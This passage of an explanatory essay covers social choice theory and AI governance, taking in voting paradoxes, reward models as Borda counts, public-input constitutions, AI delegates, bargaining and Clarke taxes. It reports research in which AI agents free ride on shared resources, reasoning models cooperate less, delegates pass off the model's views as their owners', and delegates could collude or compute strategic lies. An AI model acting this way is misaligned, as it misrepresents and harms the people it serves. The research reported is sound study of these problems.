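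Splitting the money doesn't solve the problem. If each option got a third, the 67 voters who prefer health to tax cuts could vote to move some money from tax cuts to health. A different majority could then move it from health to debt reduction, and another could move it back to tax cuts.

Real electorates may not have many cycles like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that cycles would be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but can be much rarer if people's views depart even slightly from this pattern. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and an AI could come up with thousands of versions of a budget, whereas a parliament usually debates a few.

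Some voting rules never produce circular rankings, but they can produce different winners from the same votes. The Borda count gives an option no points for each voter who ranks it last, one point for each who ranks it second to last, and so on. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices and counts again. Ranked pairs compares every pair of options and, if there is a cycle, ignores the narrowest majority. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which each of these rules produces a different winner. An AI ordered to obey those 23 people could defend any of the three results.

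### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every rule of this kind has some such defect. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
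2. It always produces a consistent group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

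Majority voting on each pair of options meets all the conditions except the ban on cycles. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it breaks the fourth condition. In the budget vote, health wins under the Borda count with 102 points, against 101 for tax cuts and 97 for debt reduction. Suppose a slightly smaller tax cut is added as a fourth option. If every voter ranks it last, health still wins, by 202 points to 201. If every voter ranks it just below the full tax cut, the full tax cut wins by 201 to 169, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether health is better than the full tax cut.

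Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all his conditions in every case. Someone would have to decide which condition an obedient AI may break, and the people it obeys might disagree about that too. The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That goes too far, because sometimes one option beats every other by a clear majority, and then it is reasonable to say that the public wants it.

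### Reasons to vote dishonestly

An obedient AI has to rely on what people tell it they want, and people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose the AI asks 100 voters to choose between health spending and tax cuts, and then between the winner and debt reduction. If everyone votes honestly, debt reduction wins, which is the worst result for the 35 voters who most want health spending. But if 18 of them vote for tax cuts in the first round, tax cuts beat health spending by 51 to 49 and then beat debt reduction.

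Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, always pick exactly one winner, and have at least three options that could win. Under any such rule, either one person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or in at least one situation a single voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

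The theorem doesn't establish how often people would lie about their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would need to know a lot about other people's preferences, and that under some voting rules it can be extremely hard to calculate which lie would work. AI weakens this protection, because a personal assistant that followed the polls could do the calculation for its user. A government AI might try to detect the lies and correct for them, but then it would be overruling what people told it.

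### Majorities that contradict each other

People's wishes about policy usually depend on their beliefs, and majorities can also hold beliefs that contradict each other. Suppose three equally large blocs in a parliament are deciding whether to close schools during an outbreak of a new virus. All three agree that schools should close if the risk is serious and closing them would work, and should otherwise stay open.

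| Bloc | Is the risk serious? | Would closing schools work? | Should schools close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green | Yes | No | No |
| Blue | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members think the risk is serious, and most think closing the schools would work, so an AI that followed the majority's beliefs would close them. But it would keep them open if it followed the majority's view of the policy. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, and they showed that it can arise in any group that makes connected judgements.

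*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most of them think the danger is serious, most think the device would work, and most think the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three oppose the sacrifice, because each rejects one of the reasons for it.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid this kind of inconsistency if it accepts every set of consistent individual judgements, treats everyone alike, and decides every question in the same way. A group therefore sometimes has to ignore the majority on at least one question, and an obedient AI would have to know on which question to do so.

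This is a problem for Sætra's proposal that people should settle fundamental values and an AI should work out the policies. An AI that worked from people's reasons could arrive at a policy that every one of them opposes, like the workers' pay sacrifice. Sætra could reply that the AI would determine whether closing schools works, so nobody would need to vote on it. That would solve part of the problem, but whether a risk is "serious" depends partly on how much people are willing to give up to avoid it.

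Inconsistencies can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well refuse. An AI that held an instant poll on every question would accumulate such conflicting commitments much faster than a party does.

### How AI training already combines judgements

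AI companies have to combine conflicting judgements when they train chatbots. In the standard method of training on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The reward model usually relies on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single true quality and that people's choices vary only because of random error. If two answers have qualities a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b).

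But people also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that people prefer an answer to another one. This gives the same ranking as counting points in a Borda election. A company that trains a chatbot this way is in effect holding such an election, perhaps without knowing it.

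The paper illustrates the result with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families. Suppose that reading about the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. Mentioning the grants would produce an average gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the feedback would be against it, so the chatbot would learn to leave them out. A government that trained an AI on citizens' feedback could make the same mistake about a bus route that few people use but some badly need.

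The comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always work out from these comparisons alone which answers have the highest average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because people with the most extreme views would gain influence.

#### The case for choosing a rule deliberately

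Conitzer and colleagues argue that companies should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine their answers. Developers have often recruited people through online work platforms, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative panel, as some countries do for citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected by an AI elect representatives. Several people could then rank the same AI answers, and the company could combine their rankings using an explicit rule before training the reward model.

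Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner of a Borda count. In the budget vote, adding a slightly smaller tax cut that nobody preferred was enough to make the full tax cut win. Chatbots produce many versions of the same answer in slightly different words, so this could happen often in training.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work on these problems. The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every answer separately. A real reward model has to score answers outside its training data, so it relies on features that answers share. Researchers have proved that such a model can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other, which standard voting rules never do.

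Some newer results are more encouraging. When majority preferences form a cycle, an AI can choose at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would be more popular on average. In the budget vote, it would pick health 36% of the time, debt reduction 34% and tax cuts 30%. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Gölz and colleagues that, under the Bradley–Terry model with one comparison per person, this approach limits the worst possible loss of average benefit about as well as any method can. They also report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person can provide enough information to pursue other goals, such as favouring answers that benefit everyone over those that divide people.

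A lottery is more reasonable for a chatbot than for a government. Over millions of conversations, every popular view gets its share, but a country usually passes only one budget a year. Companies can also train several models for people with different values, or let one model adapt to each user. A government mostly has to make one law for everybody, and Conitzer and colleagues note that adopting two systems for the whole United States would amount to splitting the country in two.

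*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers AI systems whose actions affect many people at once, as a government's do. It presents a method for building in social goals other than maximizing total welfare, but somebody still has to choose the goal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the manipulation of feedback and the governance of training among the unsolved problems.

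The people who rate chatbots' answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful or harmful, and have not voted on questions like tax policy. Companies also train models on written principles, which reduces their dependence on raters. But someone has to write the principles and decide which should prevail when they conflict.

### Who writes the objective

An AI that governed would need an objective that specified whose wishes count, how to combine them and which decisions no majority may make. Even unanimous wishes can conflict with personal freedom, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. He imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides for himself,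 Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. An AI told to satisfy both men would make Prude read it, unless its objective protected people's right to choose their own books.

Whoever writes the AI's objective decides such questions for everyone. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers mostly set the values of today's models and that the public has little chance to influence them.

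In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help pick rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for large discussions. Anthropic, which already trained its models on a list of written principles it calls a constitution, then trained a model on the public's version. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, found that this model showed less social bias than a similar model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

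The organisers had to choose a voting rule for this exercise too. They favoured statements with support in every opinion group that Polis identified, instead of simply counting votes. This rule gives minorities some protection, but a different one could have produced a different constitution. The stakes were also much lower than for a government, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can use another chatbot.

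In a February 2026 podcast interview quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, Amodei said that Claude's constitution could involve "systems of representative government having input", but that he wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow. In September he told CBS that a combination of democratically elected governments might exercise some kind of joint oversight of AI, which he said would take years. Those governments would need a rule for combining their conflicting wishes.

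Legislatures act slowly, which is a good reason not to ask them to approve every change to a chatbot's behaviour. It is a weaker reason to keep them from setting the main goals, since they already set goals for central banks and leave the details to others. Many countries also make their constitutions slow to amend so that a temporary majority cannot rewrite them. The objective of an AI that governed a country would probably need the same protection.

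Obsolete argues that the public-input exercise is little more than market research, because companies decide whether and how to use what people tell them. The newsletter also objects that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but not whether anyone should build it. Both criticisms fairly describe the 2023 exercise, in which participants could not make Anthropic adopt their constitution. Anthropic presented the exercise as an experiment, and consulting people without giving them a vote is still better than not consulting them. But if a company had the same discretion over an AI that governed, the company would decide how much the public's wishes counted.

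A legislature could remove that discretion by adopting the objective itself, requiring the company to use it, and paying independent auditors to test the result. The legislature would still depend on the company's engineers to make the AI follow the text. Whoever drafted the objective would also have some of the power of the person who sets the order of votes, because legislators would usually choose between the versions they were given.

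### Ways around the theorems

The same theorems apply to human governments. Parliaments hold votes in some order, ministers decide which options to put forward, and citizens vote tactically. Arrow's theorem is therefore no reason to prefer human government to government by AI. It does count against the idea that people would stay in charge after a handover because the AI would simply carry out their will. An AI could be more open about these problems than a parliament usually is, for example by publishing the result under several voting rules and warning people when there was a cycle. But human governments divide these choices among many people, whereas an AI that ran everything might apply one rule to every decision.

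People can sometimes avoid the problem Arrow's theorem describes because their preferences have a common structure. Suppose voters are choosing a speed limit, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority votes never produce a cycle when preferences have this structure. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the favourites are put in order, beats every alternative.

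Choosing the median also removes the reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person rates a chatbot's answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by giving a rating of 0. The median is 6 either way.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the discursive dilemma can be avoided in a similar way if people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. Discussion may help to create such an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence consistent with this from experiments in which people deliberated before giving their opinions. Consultations like Taiwan's might therefore make cycles rarer, but a national budget involves so many separate choices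 that people's views are unlikely to fit on one line.

An AI could also ask how strongly people feel. Suppose that in the budget vote each voter scores the options from 0 to 10:

| Voters | Health spending | Tax cuts | Debt reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total points | 382 | 645 | 386 |

Now tax cuts win easily, because the voters who most want health spending like tax cuts almost as much. But the 32 voters who most want debt reduction prefer health spending to tax cuts. If they raised their score for health from 1 to 10, which they could do, health would win by 670 to 645.

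Adding up the scores also assumes that a 9 from one person means the same as a 9 from another. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, but Sen argued that governments can and sometimes must make them, for instance by comparing what people are able to do with their lives. An AI might use people's behaviour to estimate how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues mention that how long a person takes to choose can indicate this. But collecting such data about a whole country would be intrusive, and citizens would find it hard to check the AI's estimates.

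Even with perfect information about everyone's welfare, choosing a policy would still require a moral judgment. Suppose one policy gives everybody 2 units of benefit, and another gives 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The total is the same, so an AI that maximised total benefit would rank them equally, while one that gave priority to the worst off would choose the equal policy. Voters might settle some of these disputes by bargaining or paying each other, but what they could offer would depend on what they already had.

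The theorems also concern single decisions, whereas a democracy decides repeatedly. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that cycles can make a democracy more stable, because a rival coalition could defeat any winning one, which gives losers a reason to accept the result and try again. This helps an AI-run government only if people can reopen its decisions and change the rule it uses to combine their wishes. If the AI chose health spending and treated this as the people's permanent wish, the 65 of the 100 voters who prefer to pay off debt would have no way to change the decision.

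## Coordination problems that AI delegates could and could not solve

A country could give each citizen an AI delegate to vote and negotiate for them, instead of asking one AI to combine everybody's wishes. Millions of delegates could bargain over a bill in an afternoon. Supporters hope this would solve problems that people now leave to governments, or that governments handle badly. Whether it would work depends on what stops people from cooperating.

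### Four kinds of coordination problem

Two fire brigades that attend the same fires need to use the same radio channel. Neither cares which channel it is, so they can solve this matching problem with a single message.

Forty households could save money by sharing a heating network, but the network will work only if at least thirty join. Each household would like to join if enough others do, but one that pays for its connection early may lose the money if too few others follow. This is an assurance problem. Talking helps, but the households also have to trust each other's promises. A contract that binds nobody until thirty households have signed it removes this risk.

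Free riding is harder to prevent. Suppose three villages have 1 million each, which they can keep or spend on a flood barrier. Every million spent prevents half a million of damage in each village. If they all pay, each ends up with 1.5 million, compared with 1 million if none of them pays. But a village that keeps its money while the other two pay ends up with 2 million. Whatever the others do, a village is half a million better off if it doesn't pay, so the villages may understand each other perfectly and still not build the barrier.

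Finally, two towns could save 10 million a year by sharing a waste plant, but each wants most of the saving. Bargaining over how to divide it may delay the plant for years.

Most real negotiations involve several of these problems. Countries that share a fishery have to agree on how to measure the catch, trust that the others will ratify the treaty, stop their own fleets from cheating, and divide the quota. AI delegates should be very good at agreeing on measurements and establishing trust, since they can exchange messages and conditional promises on behalf of people who would never have met. Cheating and the division of the quota depend on what people want, which faster communication doesn't change.

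### A delegate for every citizen

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. His website, *Augmented Democracy*, describes it as using digital twins, which are software models of particular people, to let citizens take part directly in many more decisions. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes that each citizen's delegate should vote on every bill. Scott Alexander calls his version of the idea a "Parliament of Angels".

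All of them want to avoid choosing between representatives who may ignore their voters and direct votes on laws few people have time to read. Alexander's example is California, where voters decide many laws directly. He imagines an interest group proposing an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and, in a clause near the bottom, gives the group $10 billion. An AI delegate that read the whole act would notice that clause.

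#### Learning what the citizen wants

Alexander suggests that people could train their delegates by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and listing where they disagree with that pundit. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as an AI that votes as its owner would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours on negotiations. Lavi's delegate would follow its owner's actual preferences more closely. The difference matters when a delegate votes against something its owner has said, because she can't easily tell whether it misread her or she lacked a fact that would have changed her mind.

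*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an experiment on predicting people's choices that Gudiño-Rosero ran with Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

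The models predicted people's choices better than party loyalty alone would. When left-wing volunteers picked a policy from Lula's programme, every model predicted it at least 80% of the time, while a rule that people always back their own side's proposals was right 71% of the time. But a delegate that was right 77% of the time would cast about 23 of every 100 votes against its owner's wishes. All six models were also more accurate for college-educated people than for others.

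The models in the Brazilian experiment are now old, and they had very little information about each person. Better information helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that detailed personal information made digital twins much better at reproducing individuals' answers. Yet the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they modelled only about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence.

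Mistakes about individual citizens would matter less if they cancelled out across a country. In the Brazilian data, the choices of a random 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for other people raised this to about 75%. So a model that predicts individual citizens poorly can still improve an estimate of what the public wants.

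But mistakes don't cancel out if the same model makes them about a whole group of people. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models the profiles of Americans who had told a survey how they voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of 5,141 votes correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3 points off on the overall result. However, it put men's support for the Democratic candidate 10.6 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high. Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people.

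Attempts to make the predictions fairer had mixed results. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced Claude's largest error for men or women by 42%. Leaving race out moved its estimate of Black voters' support for the Democrat from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. Qi and colleagues also told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community. This raised the error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although the sample had only 89 of them. A government that used delegates would need to check their votes against those of real people in each group, since an accurate overall result can hide errors like these.

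#### Negotiating, voting and being overruled

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working version of the whole process, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their owners. Each agent interviews its owner and keeps notes on her views. On a schedule she sets, it joins discussions where it judges that it knows enough to represent her, and writes an opinion for her. Agents can also propose statements that the group might agree on. Every agent ranks the proposals, and a voting rule picks the winner. The owner can later edit or withdraw anything her agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result.

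Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions that followed an interview about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 without interviews and 0.649 with them, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about the owner did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The agents were probably presenting some of the model's own views as their owners' views.

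Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing in their lives. They would presumably pay more attention to a vote on their taxes. But a national legislature makes hundreds of decisions a year, and a delegate's vote would stand unless its owner stepped in, so citizens would have only a veto over most of their own votes.

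Letting owners check their delegates also weakens the secret ballot. If a woman can see how her delegate voted, her husband or employer may insist on seeing it too, and she could sell her vote by proving to the buyer that her delegate voted as agreed. Lavi replies that banks and armies manage to protect digital secrets, and that people now care less about political anonymity. Better security would keep out hackers, but it wouldn't stop a husband or employer from pressuring her to show them the vote.

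Delegates would still need a rule for turning their votes into laws, so voting cycles and control of the agenda would remain problems. The philosopher Ted Lechterman argues in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that the experts who designed the algorithms would become kingmakers. Electing these experts would probably be the legitimate way to authorise them, but it would bring back representatives. Lavi worries most that only people with power could set up the system, and that they would then have to give up that power.

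### The hope of cheap bargaining

Delegates could also make private deals, which might remove the need for some laws. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining is easy enough. Suppose a music venue would earn 500 by staying open for an extra hour, and the family next door would lose sleep it values at 300. If the family has a right to quiet, the venue can pay it 400 for permission, and both gain. If the venue has a right to make noise, it stays open, because the family wouldn't pay the 500 or more needed to stop it. The venue stays open either way, but the family is much better off if it has the right to quiet.

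Bargains like this are rare because finding everyone affected, negotiating and enforcing the deal usually cost more than the deal is worth. Economists call these transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically. Obadia (2026) set out a research programme for ARIA, a British government research agency, based on the similar idea that AI representatives could negotiate and check agreements cheaply.

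Krier gives the fullest version of this hope in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the delegate of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street. A lorry's delegate either pays the family and its neighbours or chooses another route. In another example, the delegates of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. A city could then replace some of its bans with prices that reflect how much each person cares.

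Krier does not think delegates could replace the state. Courts would have to make the lorry company pay, and voters or judges would have to decide who starts with which rights. A poor farmer might sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. Some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, should not be allowed at any price. Krier also discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that nobody can enforce a contract against the ruler. A human or AI government that controlled the courts and police could break a deal it had made with citizens' delegates.

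Some transaction costs are also useful. A reader of Krier's essay noted that AI has made tailored job applications so easy to send that an application no longer shows that someone wants the job. Similarly, a council that receives 50,000 objections to a bus lane learns little if delegates wrote them all without any effort from the objectors.

Easier negotiation helps least with free riding. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI and so leave fewer customers able to afford the firms' products. A worker's delegate could bargain with her own employer, but most of the harm comes from other firms. An agreement among the firms to limit automation wouldn't last, because each does better if it automates while the others hold back. The paper concludes that the obstacle is the firms' incentives, which would remain however easy negotiation became. The three villages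 would have the same trouble with their flood barrier unless something made their promises binding.

### What people keep to themselves

*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) explains that Coase's argument also assumes that bargainers know how much a deal is worth to each other. Usually they don't, and they have reasons to mislead each other.

Suppose a city wants to buy a plot of land for a clinic. The owner would accept anything over 50, and the city would pay anything up to 70, but neither knows the other's limit. If they agreed to split the difference between their stated limits, the price would be 60 if both were honest. The owner could raise it to 65 by claiming that her limit was 60, and the city has a similar reason to understate its own limit. If both exaggerate too much, they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

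One way to give both sides a reason to be honest is to charge the city the lowest price the owner says it will accept, 50, and give the owner the highest price the city says it will pay, 70. Neither side can then get a better price by lying, because each side's price depends only on what the other reports. But someone else has to provide the missing 20.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when it is uncertain whether the buyer values something more than the seller does, no voluntary scheme can complete every worthwhile sale without outside money. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) explains that the sale can be efficient only if a planner covers some of the losses. The theorem applies however fast or clever the negotiators are, because it concerns what they have reason to reveal.

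The loss may be modest when only two parties are involved. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible scheme completes a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 higher than the seller's. The city would not get its clinic, because its limit is only 20 higher. But two delegates using the scheme could still capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the available gains from trade.

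George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the problem becomes much worse in large groups. Suppose a million people could clean their city's air for 40 each. Each person values clean air at somewhere between 0 and 100, and the average is 50, so the project is worth its cost. But one person's stated value almost never decides whether the project goes ahead, so everyone has a reason to understate theirs and pay less. If anyone may refuse to take part, the chance that the project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows, even though it becomes almost certain that the project would be worthwhile.

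Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents would face this difficulty. He proposes that homeowners join a "bargaining club", in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept to allow something like an ugly building nearby. The club then makes the developer one offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier says exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. But if every homeowner has to agree, the price must satisfy the most reluctant one, who can raise it by asking for more. Krier would discourage this by charging people who name very high prices, and by making those who block a project compensate everyone who would have gained from it. These rules are sensible, but someone would have to impose them, because a stubborn homeowner would never join a voluntary club that had them.

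AI might get around the theorems by making private information less private. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that artificial agents may create new ways to overcome differences in what each side knows. For example, two delegates could let a trusted program inspect both owners' profiles and reveal only whether a deal is possible. But the owner of the land could exaggerate to her own delegate while training it. To detect this, a program would have to know more about her than most people would want any program to know.

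### A tax that makes honesty pay

A government can get honest answers if it may compel people to take part. In 1971, Edward Clarke described a way to do this, now called the Clarke tax. Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Carla, are considering a footbridge that costs 90, and would split the cost equally. It is worth 60 to Ana, 20 to Ben and 25 to Carla, a total of 105, so they should build it.

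The council asks each person what the bridge is worth to them and subtracts their share of 30. It builds the bridge if the total of these net values is positive. A person whose answer changes the decision is called pivotal and pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bridge | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Share of the cost | 30 | 30 | 30 |
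| Net value | +30 | −10 | −5 |
| Total net value for the other two | −15 | +25 | +20 |
| Clarke tax | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Final gain or loss | +15 | −10 | −5 |

Without Ana's answer, the council would not build the bridge, because Ben and Carla would lose a total of 15 from it. Ana is therefore pivotal and pays a tax of 15. Ben and Carla pay no tax, because the council would still build the bridge if it left out either one's answer.

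None of them can gain by lying on their own. Ana would still pay 15 if she claimed the bridge was worth 100 to her. If her real net value were only 10, she could get the bridge by exaggerating, but the tax of 15 would exceed her gain. Ben could block the bridge by claiming a loss of more than 25, but he would then be pivotal and pay 25 to avoid losing 10.

Ben and Carla still end up worse off than if nobody had suggested a bridge. Ana's tax happens to equal their combined loss, but giving them the money would reward exaggeration, even though it would seem fair. If Ben knew that the council would compensate him for whatever loss he reported, he could claim 20 instead of 10. The council would still build the bridge, and he would make a profit of 10. If Carla also added 10 to her loss, the total would become negative and the council would wrongly cancel the bridge. To keep the reports honest,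 the council has to spend the tax in a way that doesn't depend on what people report, and here the tax uses up the entire benefit of the bridge.

Ben would leave the scheme if he could, since he pays 30 for a bridge worth 20 to him, so some authority has to be able to make him pay. AI delegates could report everyone's values in seconds, but the three neighbours would still need a government and have to decide who controls it.

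Delegates could also make the Clarke tax easier to cheat. If Ben and Carla each claimed a loss of 35, the council would not build the bridge. Neither would pay any tax, because either claim would have been enough to block it. Two neighbours could easily arrange this, but thousands of strangers would find it hard without delegates to organise them. The method also measures value in money, so it gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. Krier would keep equal votes for decisions about what a community values, and use bargaining mainly for commercial matters such as delivery routes.

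### AI agents that share resources

Experiments show how AI agents handle free riding. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake for twelve months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if they take much more, the fish soon run out. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Other versions involve a shared pasture and a polluted river.

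Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the whole year in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. Many of the failures came from poor reasoning about the future, and AI has since become much better at this kind of reasoning.

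Better reasoning does not reliably make agents more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models were more likely than other models to free ride and to avoid the losses that came with punishing cheats. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some of the more capable models cooperated less even when they lost nothing by helping and their instructions told them to cooperate. Small rewards for helping increased cooperation.

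*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six recent models in four games, including one with the same payoffs as the villages' flood barrier. All of the models chose the selfish option when they played only once. Playing repeatedly helped, but much less when partners kept changing, as they would in a large country. The two changes that worked best were letting players sign contracts that paid them for cooperating and letting them hand their decision to a mediator, which announced in advance how it would act depending on which other players had also done so.

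The contract and the mediator both need someone with authority. A contract works only if somebody enforces it, and the mediator resembles a very small government that people are free to join. The results also suggest a conflict between loyalty and cooperation. A delegate that served its owner faithfully would free ride whenever she would benefit from it and approve of it. If a company trained its delegates to contribute anyway, she could switch to a competitor's more selfish delegate. Krier expects competition to make delegates more loyal to their owners, which could make free riding worse.

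In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the fishing agents govern themselves. Agents based on eight newer models wrote laws as short computer programs, voted on them and lived under them. When the lake could feed all five agents, self-government raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%, but this increase could be due to chance after correcting for six such comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

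In these poorer communities, agents often drafted laws to expel a member but voted them down. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share of successful runs only to 15%. Giving the community a reserve of resources at the start raised it to 27.5%, and all five members survived in 10 of those 11 successful runs. A run counted as a success if the agents expelled somebody and nobody else starved, so a higher success rate did not always mean a better government. The result with the reserve is more useful for real governments, because the reserve let the agents share losses without choosing a victim.

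Rehm also put the same expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the expulsion would be immediate and the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. Showing the voters the full code did not eliminate this difference. If AI delegates in a real parliament behaved this way, whoever wrote the summaries of bills would have a lot of influence over it.

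### AI mediators

AI can also help people negotiate without taking their place. A 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI then drafted statements that the whole group might support and revised them after participants criticised them. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

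Later work has shown how limited such agreement can be. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a joint statement from the opinions on Habermolt, using two AI models as judges. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best represented the participants, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A simple instruction to be specific produced more practical statements, but fewer agents recognised them as their own. A group can often agree on a general goal, such as affordable housing, but may no longer agree when a proposal names a particular street.

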